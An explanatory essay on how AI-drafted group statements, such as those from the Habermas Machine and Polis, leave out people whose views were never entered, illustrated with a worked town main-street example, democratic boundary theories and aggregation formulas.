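# How AI-drafted group statements treat people whose views were never entered

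## What a group statement is and who can be missing from it

A group statement is a text that a language model drafts from people's written opinions and that somebody then presents as the view of a group. A language model is a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. Trained facilitators used to draft these statements by hand, reading every contribution and looking for wording that most people could accept. Software now does much of this. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation practitioner, lists Dembrane, Go Vocal, Pol.is, Remesh and Cortico among the tools that help organisers analyse what people tell them and find points of agreement.

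The opinions, votes and critiques that a drafting system receives are its *entered views*. They usually come from a small number of people, while the statement may affect many more. The *affected public* is everyone with a claim to be considered, whether or not they took part. An *absent stakeholder* is a person whom the statement affects or claims to speak for, but whose views nobody entered. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who build these systems, point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a deliberation feeding into real policy can affect far more people than took part in it, and that any assessment should include the negative effects on those left out.

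### The main-street case

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its main street to cars, and the council asks five residents to write a paragraph each. A shopkeeper worries about deliveries. A father wants his children to walk to school safely, and a student wants to cycle safely. A café owner would like tables outside. A retired teacher misses the days when people stopped to talk. A model uses these paragraphs to draft a statement on the town's behalf that all five can accept: "We believe that the main street should close to cars during the day, with access for deliveries in the early morning."

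Nobody asked the woman who cares for her disabled brother and drives him to the pharmacy on the main street. He can walk only a few steps and cannot understand or answer a written question. The council publishes the statement as the view of the town, so its "we" includes both of them.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes a group statement that a model drafted on whether to lower speed limits. Of the three people who had written opinions, two were broadly content with the limits and the third wanted them lowered to cut pollution and deaths. The model's draft began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and went on to ask for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of fast driving. Someone who read only that text could not tell that "we" meant three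 people from a crowdsourcing site. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody might present such a consensus as unanimous and so misrepresent a minority within the group. The same wording can also mislead readers about people outside the group, who had no chance to dissent.

A group statement can be worded to claim less. Tessler and colleagues note that a system can produce a text of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". If the council had published its draft as the view of five named residents, the carer would still have been absent, but nobody would have attributed views to her that she had not expressed.

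### How a draft comes about

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

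1. The five residents each write an opinion in private. In the experiments people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, perhaps 32 of them, with different wordings and compromises.
3. A second model estimates how each resident would rank the candidates, given what that resident wrote. This is the *agreement predictor*, a model that estimates how much a given person would agree with a given statement. The papers call it a personalised reward model.
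4. An *aggregation rule*, meaning a formula or voting rule that turns individual scores or rankings into one choice, picks the winner. The effect is a simulated election with five predicted ballots.
5. The residents see a few statements produced in this way and rank them for themselves. The top one comes back to them, and each writes a private critique.
6. The system drafts again with the critiques in hand, and the residents rank the revised statements.

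The whole round took about fifteen minutes per question. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and they usually preferred the revised statement to the first one.

Every step uses material from the five. If the shopkeeper dislikes the draft, he can influence it through his predicted ballot, his real ranking and his critique. The carer has none of these, so whether the draft serves her depends on what the others wrote and on the details of the selection formulas. The main measure of success has the same limit, because it counted approval only from the people who had written the opinions. Tessler and colleagues say that real use would require choosing participants carefully so that a balanced and diverse community of stakeholders takes part. But the 2026 paper places the gathering of opinions outside the scope of its discussion, which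 in practice leaves whoever runs the exercise to notice who is missing.

A system can also return a *slate*, a short list of statements each meant to represent a different part of the public. For the main street, one statement might favour closure and another might ask for an exemption for disabled passengers. Slates have their own standard of fairness, *justified representation*, which requires the list to at least partly represent any large enough group with a shared view.

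### Ways of being absent

People go missing for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Many people are missing from a group statement because the sample did not include them. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a public question, typically have 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, call this a tiny fraction of the people affected. A group of five leaves out even more people. If 2% of townspeople regularly drive a disabled relative, a random group of five will include none of them about 90% of the time.

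Matching the sample to the population helps only with the traits that the organisers match on. For one of the Habermas Machine experiments, a specialist organisation recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population in age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. None of those traits would pick out the carer. Adding disability to the list might not either, as a dispute in the English city of York suggests. In 2021 the city council stopped holders of blue badges, the British parking permit for disabled people, from parking in pedestrianised streets in the centre. The Consultation Institute's *Council fails to consider impact of pedestrian zones on blue badge holders* reports council figures showing that 61 percent of disabled respondents to its consultation supported extending the car-free streets, against 67 percent of everyone else. Many blind and partially sighted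 people liked the streets because walking became easier. A disabled person who cannot get to the shops without a car has a different interest, which is not visible in the 61 percent figure. "For some people, a car is a mobility aid," one campaigner said in BBC's *Campaigners welcome end of disabled parking ban*. A later administration lifted the ban after a campaign that included a petition with 2,000 signatures.

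Others receive an invitation and stay silent. *Non-response* is the failure to take part by people who were invited or eligible, and a single participation rate doesn't show when or why they dropped out. Jiménez-Pernett (2023), in *How to Account for Asymmetries in Deliberative Dialogues*, recommends reporting separately who dropped out when the organisers drew up the sample, when they tried to make contact, and after that, whether by declining, being unable to take part or failing to turn up. If the council had invited the carer to an evening meeting and she had no one to sit with her brother, it could not infer her view of the street from her absence. Town halls and public hearings exclude working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers in much the same way, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Some people also stay away because they expect to be dismissed, sometimes after a bad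 experience at an earlier meeting.

Eligibility rules exclude more people before any invitation goes out. All participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were adult UK residents. They were asked whether to lower the voting age to 16, but no 16-year-old was eligible to answer. They were also asked whether the country should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter. Support among participants rose from 39 to 51 percent after deliberation, in which people still hoping to enter had no part. Researchers can reasonably limit an experiment to adults in one country, but a government that used the resulting statement would have to defend that limit. The same issue arises in the main-street case with villagers who live outside the town boundary but use its pharmacy. Whether they are owed a say is a matter for theories of who belongs to the group.

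Some of those affected by a decision cannot express a view at all. In *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, Jamison (2026) includes in this group very young children, people with severe cognitive impairments, animals and future generations, and argues that they are often the majority of those affected by health and environmental policy. Jamison's central point is that no method of aggregation, however good, can register information from someone who cannot produce a signal. This limits how far AI can reduce absence by making room for more opinions. Tessler and colleagues estimate that a model from 2024 could already take in a thousand opinions at once. That is enough room to include the carer, but it would not help her brother unless someone spoke for him. Jamison proposes giving caregivers a formal role of that kind. By leaving out the carer, the council lost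 the likeliest source of information about both her and her brother.

Organisers can be too quick to decide that someone belongs in this category. A 2013 project by Shaping Our Lives, a British organisation run by users of health and social care services, looked at who gets left out when services try to involve the people they serve. *PPI Or User Involvement* recounts that the project's list included people in prisons and welfare institutions, people who sign or do not speak, and people whom others thought too severely impaired to be able to contribute or to want to. It also included "unwanted" voices, people likely to tell the authorities something they would rather not hear. Many of the people on the list could have answered if asked in a suitable way.

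Another kind of stand-in is an *AI representative*, a language model that writes opinions or critiques on behalf of an absent person or group. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where such a model interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins deliberations while the user is away. This could suit the carer, who has opinions but no free evenings, though not her brother, who could not give the interview.

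People can also be missing from the data that trained the models, even if they took part in the group. The Habermas Machine was trained on data from 2,110 people on a crowdsourcing platform, and people over 65 were under-represented among them. Even if the retired teacher in the main-street group writes a clear paragraph, the system might therefore predict poorly which statements she would accept. Tessler and colleagues raise the same worry about people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since the system did equally well with the demographically matched sample. But an overall result can hide problems in a subgroup, and the researchers call for targeted tests.

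### Absent or ignored

Suppose the council had asked the carer, and she had written her paragraph, but the final statement still closed the street without mentioning disabled passengers. She would still have a grievance, though no longer about being left out. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called leaving people out of the forum external exclusion. She called the carer's new situation internal exclusion, in which people are present but, in the words Jiménez-Pernett quotes, "lack effective opportunity to influence the thinking of others". Researchers measure the two separately. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) describes one set of measures that compares participants with the target population, and another for how often participants in a minority contribute.

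People can put their views on record and still be ignored. Residents of West Dulwich, in London, compiled a 53-page dossier on the likely effects of a plan to limit motor traffic in their area. BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* reported that in May 2025 the High Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and the judge found that Lambeth Council had wrongly failed to consider the dossier before starting an 18-month trial. The court could base its ruling on the dossier, rather than on whether the scheme worked, because the dossier existed and anyone could compare it with the council's decision. *Inclusion strategies in multi-stakeholder dialogues* cites a similar case from health research, a study in which patients' and caregivers' perspectives were missing from the outcome of dialogues with medical professionals despite deliberate efforts to include them.

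An investigator can check whether a draft ignored someone by looking for what that person wrote, but an absent person has left nothing to look for. Most current safeguards are therefore of limited use to absent people. Dembrane, one of the products in the Consultation Guru post, lets participants check and challenge the AI's reading of their conversation before they leave the room, which is good protection for those present. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes that AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said, traceable to the evidence and open to challenge by those it represents. The main-street statement could fully meet the first two standards with the carer missing. The third would help her only if she learned of the statement in time and the council let an outsider object.

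Finding out how a statement treats absent people requires asking them. The simplest measure is the *inclusion gap*, which is the average agreement with a statement among people whose views were entered minus the average among people whose views were not. If all five participants rate a statement 6 on a seven-point scale and a sample of other townspeople rate it 4 on average, the gap is 2. If the carer takes the student's place in the group and the draft ignores her views, she rates it 1. The participants' average then falls to 5 and the gap shrinks to 1, although nobody outside the group likes the statement any better. Because a small gap can mean that a statement serves participants badly too, both averages should be reported with the gap.

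## Deciding who belongs to the group

Measuring an inclusion gap requires knowing who counts as left out, which depends on who belongs to the group. In the main-street case, the council decided this without discussion when it let five residents represent the town. Political theorists have long argued over how to decide who belongs, mostly in the context of voting rights, and who counts as absent depends on which of their principles is applied.

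### Why a vote cannot settle it

Before people can vote on who belongs to a group, somebody has to decide who may take part in that vote. Suppose the five residents vote on whether to admit two villagers who live outside the town and use its pharmacy, and refuse by three to two. If the villagers had also voted, both in favour, the result would have been four to three for admitting them. We cannot tell which result is the democratic one without first knowing who should have voted. Theorists call this the *boundary problem*. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that holding an earlier vote to settle the question does not help, because somebody would have to decide who votes in that one too, and so on without end.

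Most scholars reject the idea that democratic theory should take existing groups as given, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin noted in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). On that view, a town already has a boundary, and democracy is about how the people inside it make decisions together. These scholars object that democratic theory could not then criticise any restriction on who may vote, so even white-ruled Rhodesia would pass as a democracy.

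Existing boundaries have a better defence. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should mark the limits of a democratic people. Miller's reasoning often favours the same answer, because people who share a territory usually have interlocking interests, so a person who loses one vote can expect to win others later. That is some reason to respect the town's boundary too, since, according to *Boundaries of political communities and the all affected principle*, disputes over local boundaries are the same kind of dispute as those over state borders. But this argument does not justify choosing these five residents from within the town.

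### The all-affected principle

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin reaches the principle by asking why electorates usually follow territory and shared history. The best answer is that neighbours tend to affect one another's interests. If so, those interlinked interests are the reason to group people together, and territory is only a rough guide to them. The principle also covers people whom a law harms but does not bind. For example, a national fishing quota binds only the country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

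The difficulty is deciding what "affected" means. Suppose it means the people whom the decision actually affects. If the council closes the street, the carer can no longer drive her brother to the pharmacy, so she should have had a say. If the council keeps it open, her life doesn't change, so she had no claim to one. The council would have to know its decision before it could list the people entitled to make it, so Goodin concludes that this version is incoherent.

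Goodin's alternative includes everyone whom at least one possible outcome would affect, compared with how things are now. The carer then has a claim whatever the council decides. But the possible outcomes depend on the agenda the council sets. It asked about closing the street in the daytime, though it could have asked about moving the pharmacy or building a bypass through the next village. Once every agenda it might have set counts, almost nobody can be ruled out of the group. Goodin accepts this and says that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests international law as a substitute, with compensation for people whose interests suffer.

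Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that including too many people does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and so make no difference to the outcome. This is doubtful for a group statement. Random votes cancel out only in large numbers, and a system drafting from five opinions would treat a paragraph by someone with no stake as a fifth of the group. That person would also take a place that the carer could have had.

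Two chapters in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) suggest ways to make the principle manageable. Goodin proposes layers of government, each open to everyone its decisions affect, with local matters decided locally. Warren limits "affected" to essential interests, meaning those that bear on a person's ability to develop and to govern her own life, and would give people a stronger claim the more they have at stake. Education and security count as essential interests, but getting into a sold-out film does not. By this standard, the carer's claim looks stronger than the café owner's wish for outdoor tables. Somebody still has to judge the stakes, and Goodin warns that people will exaggerate them if an organiser simply asks.

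A more basic objection is that having something at stake may give no right to take part. Candidates for a job have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, and nobody thinks they should sit on it. Miller argues that affected people can normally demand only that whoever decides give their interests due consideration. Defenders of the principle reply that it applies only within the limits set by other people's rights, such as a university's right to choose its staff. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, finds this reply insufficient because, even with the candidates excluded, a university may reasonably leave the choice to a small committee that includes outside experts, although the whole department will have to work with the new colleague.

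The objection seems right about votes, but it does not excuse the council. To give the carer's interests due consideration, the council has to know what they are, and the drafting system had only what five people had written. She therefore has a complaint even under the weaker demand, though the council could meet that demand by phoning her rather than including her in the group. A statement that begins "We believe" also attributes an opinion to her, and considering her interests would not be enough to justify that.

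### The all-subjected principle

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, under which everyone who must obey a decision should have a say in it. Miller, who thinks it the better of the two, traces an early version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The argument for it appeals to personal autonomy, because a body that can make and enforce rules for people might come to dominate them, and a voice and a vote give them some protection. Under this principle, job candidates have no claim to a say in the committee's decision, because the committee does not govern them.

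"Subject to" is also open to interpretation. It can mean that a law binds a person or that somebody can force her to comply, and *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić, 2020) notes many different formulations. Beckman's *The Boundaries of Democracy* applies a theory of this kind beyond the state, to workplaces, social clubs and religious institutions.

Supporters hoped the principle would pick out a smaller and more definite group. Goodin thinks it also expands, because states make laws that apply to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Miller replies that a hypothetical threat of punishment does not subject anyone in the relevant sense. He holds that a person has a claim only if she lives under rules that actually shape her life by opening some options and closing others.

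The same dispute arises on a small scale over banning cars from the main street. The ban would apply to anyone who drives there, including a tourist who comes once. Tourists must follow local road rules without having voted on them, and Goodin treats them as an understandable exception because they do not intend to stay. It is harder to justify excluding a villager who drives in every week for a prescription, because the ban would change how he lives.

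The principle can also be too narrow. Miller imagines a residents' association that plans to plant trees and repaint buildings. The association gives nobody orders, yet he thinks a resident should be able to take part. Most group statements give no orders either. The text about the main street forbids nothing, and drivers will be bound only if the council later makes a traffic order. On a strict reading of the principle, nobody is subject to the statement, so nobody can complain about being left out.

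A defender of the principle can reply that it should apply to the decision the statement informs. If the council means to act on the text, everyone who would have to obey the resulting order has a claim to belong to the group. This includes the carer and the weekly visitor. It still leaves out a family in the next village who do not drive but whose road will carry the diverted traffic.

Being offered a say may not be enough either. Valentini describes a neighbourhood that votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident could have voted but did not, and Valentini thinks the offer of a vote does not oblige him to contribute. By the same reasoning, an invitation the carer never answered would not make the statement the carer's own.

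### Habermas's discourse principle

Jürgen Habermas was concerned with what makes a norm valid rather than who may vote. His *discourse principle* is that only those norms are valid that "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse" (Habermas 1998, in *Communicative Ethics*). Practical discourse here is discussion in which people try to convince one another by giving reasons. Under a companion principle, universalisation, everyone concerned has to accept the foreseeable effects that general observance of the norm would have on each individual's interests and values.

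The word "could" makes possible agreement the standard, but Habermas wants people to find out what they could agree on by actually talking. He criticises Immanuel Kant for assuming that each person could run the test alone, by imagining himself in everyone else's situation. In a society with many ways of life, people will misunderstand one another, so each person has to judge the norm in light of how she understands herself, and nobody else can accept or reject it for her.

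A drafting system can at most estimate possible agreement. When the Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rank a draft, it runs something close to the solitary test that Habermas rejected. Participants then correct its predictions with real rankings and critiques, which the carer had no chance to do.

The estimate may also measure the wrong thing. A statement could have a high predicted ranking because its reasons convince people, which is what Habermas means by agreement, or because each person accepts it as a bargain for private advantage. Palomo Hernández (2025) makes a related criticism in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, arguing that the machine's design puts too much weight on agreement and limits participation to an individual, private space.

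Habermas holds that anyone who argues seriously already takes four rules for granted: "nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded", everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, people mean what they say, and nobody is coerced. The rule on exclusion depends on what a person could add, whether or not she has a stake. A blue badge holder from York who lived through that city's parking ban has no stake in this main street, but she could tell the five residents something none of them had thought of. The carer's brother has a great deal at stake but cannot join the discussion, so the rule does not help him, although universalisation still requires the others to consider what the closure would do to him.

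Critics call the argument circular because, they say, Habermas puts equality and inclusion into the rules of discussion and then derives a morality of equal respect from them. He replies that the rules are conditions for justifying a claim, not moral norms, and that inclusion means only that access to the discussion is unrestricted. This reply may answer the charge, but it leaves absent people with a weaker complaint under the rule. Leaving out the carer makes the statement less well justified, but it would take a further argument to show that the council had wronged her.

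### Fishkin's trilemma

A discussion that included everyone with a claim under these principles would be too large to hold. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between political equality, mass participation and deliberation, where achieving any two usually means losing the third. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each failure. A large vote can include everyone equally, but without much deliberation. Online forums let many people deliberate, but access can be unequal and organised interests can dominate. A small structured assembly can deliberate on equal terms, but it leaves out nearly everyone.

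Fishkin's own method, the Deliberative Poll, leaves most people out. Organisers draw a random sample and give its members good information and time to discuss the issue. The result supports a claim about what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Like Habermas's principle, this claim concerns a hypothetical, but the evidence for it comes from people who have actually deliberated. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, points out that a sample's precision depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so the method works for a country as well as for a town. However, the sample must be large enough and must match the population in attitudes as well as demographics. If 2% of the town regularly drive a disabled relative, a random sample of 500 would include about ten of them. A group of five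 is far too small, so the council cannot rely on Fishkin's argument.

The trilemma also justifies only some kinds of absence. Fishkin's model is ancient Athens, which chose a Council of 500 by lot from citizens who had put their names forward. Everyone on the list had the same chance of being chosen. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were not eligible, so a larger sample would not have included them. Someone has to decide who is eligible before the sampling starts. In the main-street case, a random draw could have missed the carer by chance, but the villagers were never in the draw.

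Even a good sample leaves most people to live with conclusions they had no part in reaching. This is the core of the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to giving small assemblies power. Fishkin answers that deliberation need not stop with the sample. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, on which the whole population would deliberate.

The Athenians reduced the problem by taking turns on the Council, where about one citizen in three served at least once, according to a historian Fishkin cites. Taking turns would not solve the problem for groups of five, because in a town of 20,000 adults, a new group every week would take about 77 years to include everyone.

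AI weakens one argument for leaving most people out, which is that large-scale deliberation is expensive. A model that can read a thousand paragraphs removes some of that expense. Finding people and getting them to take part still costs money, but a council with such a tool needs a better reason to hear from only five people.

### Who is missing from the main street

The table applies the principles to seven people who were not among the five. It uses Warren's narrower reading of "affected", because everyone would qualify under Goodin's, and it assumes that the council will turn the statement into a ban.

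| Absent person | Essential interests affected? | Subject to the ban? | Could contribute to the discussion? | Could a random sample of the town include them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother | Yes | Arguably, since it closes off his only way in | No | Yes, but he could not answer |
| Villager who drives in weekly for a prescription | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
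| Non-driving family on the diversion route | Yes, if the traffic is heavy | No | Yes | No |
| Townsman who drives but never uses the main street | Hardly | Formally | Perhaps | Yes |
| Tourist who drives in once | No | Formally | Perhaps | No |
| Blue badge holder from York | No | No | Yes | No |

The carer qualifies under every theory, so the council cannot defend her absence by choosing a different one. The family on the diversion route has a claim because the ban affects them, though they are not subject to it. The visitor from York belongs only in the discussion, perhaps as a witness whom the five could question. A random sample of the town would always miss four of the seven, including two with a strong claim to be heard.

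Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle such cases. She thinks the answer depends on the purpose of the exercise and on what is feasible. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she was more troubled by being unable to vote in the Brexit referendum than by having no vote in that year's American presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. Part of her explanation is that EU citizens had moved to Britain on terms that the referendum could take away. The carer would have a similar complaint if she had chosen her house because she could drive her brother to the shops.

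According to Miller, when the people deciding don't match the matter they are deciding, organisers can change who takes part, where the decision applies or which issues it covers. The council could invite the carer and the villagers, or publish the text as the view of five residents. If it cannot reach the carer in time, it can still say that the statement does not settle access for disabled passengers.

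## How the drafting process weighs someone who is not there

Suppose the council takes none of these steps and gives the five paragraphs to a drafting system. A concern like the carer's may still influence what the system writes if it appears in one of those paragraphs or in the model's training data. But the system doesn't predict a ballot for her when it picks the winning statement.

### Writing the candidates

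Bakker and colleagues, who built the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, had their model write 16 candidate statements at a time. They shuffled the opinions before each statement so that the order of the opinions would matter less.

An absent person's concern can get into a candidate statement in two ways. If the father mentions that some people cannot manage without a car, the model can turn his sentence into an exemption. The model may also add an exemption even if no participant raises the issue, because its training text probably included arguments about disabled access to car-free streets.

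The carer would be glad of that, but she could not count on it, because the same training text might lead the model to treat objections to car-free streets as a matter of convenience. A reader of the finished statement could not tell whether the exemption came from a resident or from the model, since both would appear under "We believe". An official can compare the draft with what people wrote when there are only five paragraphs, but Tessler and colleagues point out that with a thousand opinions it is hard to tell whether a statement rests on opinions that the model made up. Omissions are even harder to trace, because if the training data made an exemption less likely, nothing in the text will show it.

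Bakker and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, which means they trained it further, on drafts that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. Those participants were UK residents on a crowdsourcing site, and the researchers warn that the statements may reflect the participants' biases as well as any from the original training text. The researchers also removed practice questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, especially where the discussion could affect protected groups, including disabled people, differently. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it probably gave the model less practice with disputes in which disabled people have interests of their own.

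The experiment also left out the opinion of anyone who had not finished writing when time ran out. A council that copied this rule would leave out the opinions of residents who run out of time because they type slowly or are writing in a second language, although its attendance list would still show them as present.

Tessler and colleagues consider this step fair if the candidates, on average, reflect majority and minority views in proportion to their support within the group. The Habermas Machine had no mechanism to ensure this and only avoided offering the same candidate twice. Even a system that met this standard would not have to reflect the carer's view, which has no support within the group because she is not in it.

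### Predicting agreement

The agreement predictor scores one candidate statement for one participant at a time, so five residents and 16 candidates require 80 predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. The machine needs a written opinion to start from, so it cannot produce a ballot for the carer, who has not written one.

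Other absent people do have some influence on the draft. Bakker and colleagues trained their predictor on 10,434 pairs of ratings in which an earlier participant had clearly preferred one draft to another. If the retired teacher's paragraph does not mention deliveries, the predictor estimates her view of them from patterns in those ratings. The earlier participants were recruited through a crowdsourcing site and have never seen the street, yet they have a small influence on the draft and the carer has none. Participants rated every draft twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of those who were too inconsistent, about a third of the people who supplied training data. The researchers assumed that these people were not paying attention, which is reasonable, but the filter would also remove anyone who rated inconsistently because they found the task confusing.

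How well the predictor works depends heavily on these ratings. The Habermas Machine's predictor used a fairly small, old language model, yet it outperformed a much larger off-the-shelf model because its developers had trained it on people's actual preferences. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the training data should cover a wide range of backgrounds, viewpoints and ways of writing.

They compare this step to casting a vote, and an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot paper. Fairness requires the predictor to be equally accurate for everyone and reasonably accurate for each person. Where it is not, they suggest that the system could work with a range of likely scores instead of one best guess, ask a participant a clarifying question when it is unsure, or show people their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. The teacher would benefit from all of these remedies, but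 the system has made no prediction for the carer to correct.

### Adding up the scores

An aggregation rule then combines the predicted scores. Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *n* is the number of participants, *uᵢ* is the predicted agreement of participant *i*, and α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the rule favours the least satisfied. The system calculates W for every candidate and picks the one with the highest value.

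When α is 0, the exponents are both 1 and W is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more. At α = 5, each score is raised to the power of −4, so a score of 2 adds 81 times as much to the sum as a score of 6. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score, and the rule picks the statement whose lowest score is highest. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers use the value it approaches there, which is the *n*th root of the product of all the scores.

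Suppose statement A closes the main street during the day and allows early deliveries. Statement B does the same but lets cars carrying disabled passengers through. The shopkeeper, father, student, café owner and teacher would rate A at 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale. They would rate B at 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4, because the father still worries about cars near his children and the teacher wants no cars. The carer would rate A at 2 and B at 6.

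| Rule | A, five residents | B, five residents | A, with the carer | B, with the carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.40 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 5.38 | 4.96 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Lowest score (α without limit) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Without the carer, A wins under all three rules, and with her, B does. Changing α would not have helped her, because each of the five participants likes A at least as much as B, so A has the higher W at every value of α. The lowest-score rule was inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. But the rule considers only participants, so here it picks A to spare the teacher a statement she would rate at 4, even though the carer would rate A at 2.

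The same example shows why a well-informed generating model is not enough. The model might write statement B without prompting, but B would still lose unless the five cared enough about people like the carer to score it higher. Under the average rule, B would need more than two extra points in total, such as one more point from each of three people.

The choice of α may matter less in practice than in theory. Bakker and colleagues had the same model select statements by the average, the product and the lowest score, and people's real ratings showed none of the expected differences. The only statistically significant difference was that statements chosen for the highest average did better on the lowest score than statements chosen to maximise that score. The researchers think this is partly because choosing by the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. Withholding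 some participants' opinions, however, did make a measurable difference. Organisers who want to be fair to a minority should therefore worry first about whose scores the formula includes.

### Counting simulated ballots

The formula treats one person's 6 as equal to another's. Tessler and colleagues call this assumption questionable and say it could reward people for exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement. The Habermas Machine therefore uses rankings instead of scores in its simulated election.

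The drafting process counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time by how many people rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every other wins. If no candidate does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest victory.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the election as having two levels. The model writes 16 candidate statements, and simulated ballots select one. This happens four times, and the participants rank the four winners themselves, so they see four of 64 drafts. If one of the other 60 exempted disabled passengers, it lost on predicted ballots before any person had read it.

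Giving the carer a ballot would not have changed the result in the main-street case. The father and the teacher prefer A and the other three are indifferent, so A would still beat B by two votes to one. Her drop from 6 to 2 counts for no more than the father's drop from 6 to 5, because a ranking does not record how strongly people feel. This makes exaggeration less rewarding, but it also means that the person with the most at stake gets no extra weight.

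Chooi and colleagues object more generally that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override a minority. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement insulting a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Members of that minority could at least vote against it if they were in the group, but otherwise the count would show no opposition from them.

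One proposal gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same 70 percent of possible statements to it. In a group of six, the carer alone could block any statement to which she preferred more than five sixths of the alternatives, which in effect lets her rule out her least favourite sixth. If she is not in the group, she makes up zero percent of the voters and would have to prefer more than 100 percent of the alternatives, which is impossible. Proportional vetoes fix a weakness in how the system treats minorities who take part, but they do nothing for people who are absent.

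The guarantee can still cover people nobody asked if the organisers draw voters at random from the whole population. It then holds only up to a margin of error, ε, and a coalition whose share of the population is smaller than ε cannot block anything. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts and voters' answers needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². To protect a group that makes up 2 percent of the town, ε must be below 0.02, which makes 1/ε² more than 2,500, so five residents would be far too few.

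Having a language model write the common-ground statement directly does not replace this work. In tests with simulated voters, Chooi and colleagues found that models could write good statements this way, but that a model not properly tuned to the population produced clearly worse statements than their procedure did.

Tessler and colleagues report that when researchers removed parts of the Habermas Machine to see which contributed most, the predictor and the vote together were most responsible for statements that participants endorsed. This makes the exclusion of absent people from the count matter more, because the carer has no influence on the step that helps participants most. The aggregation rule gives designers a visible way to change how much weight different people get. Tessler and colleagues suggest that designers could use it to amplify minority voices, but they would need those people's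 rankings to do so.

### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis, an online platform on which people write short comments and vote on one another's, looks for agreement in a different way. It sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted and favours comments that every group tends to support. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define its measure, *group-aware consensus*. The score of a statement is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the second group, and so on:

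score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Polis estimates the chance that someone in a group agrees with a comment by adding one to the number of members who agreed, then dividing by the number who voted on it plus two. A group that voted on other comments but not on this one therefore gets an estimate of one half.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates makes it hard for a majority to get its way alone. *Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, explains that a single small group can keep a comment's score low by uniting against it, even if every other group supports it unanimously. The measure can even favour the smaller group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a comment that 60 of the 100 approve. The score is 0.36 if approval is equally common in both groups, but 0.43 if all 30 members of the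 smaller group and only 30 of the larger one approve.

This protection works only if the group is included. Suppose the residents who vote on the main street fall into two groups, one mainly concerned with safety and the other with trade. Statement A has an 80 percent chance of agreement in the first group and 70 percent in the second, while statement B has 70 percent in both. A wins by 0.56 to 0.49. Now suppose disabled people and their carers form a third group, with a 10 percent chance of agreeing with A and 80 percent with B. The scores become 0.056 for A and 0.392 for B, so B wins.

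Leaving out a factor is the same as multiplying by one, so the measure treats a missing group as if all its members agreed with everything.

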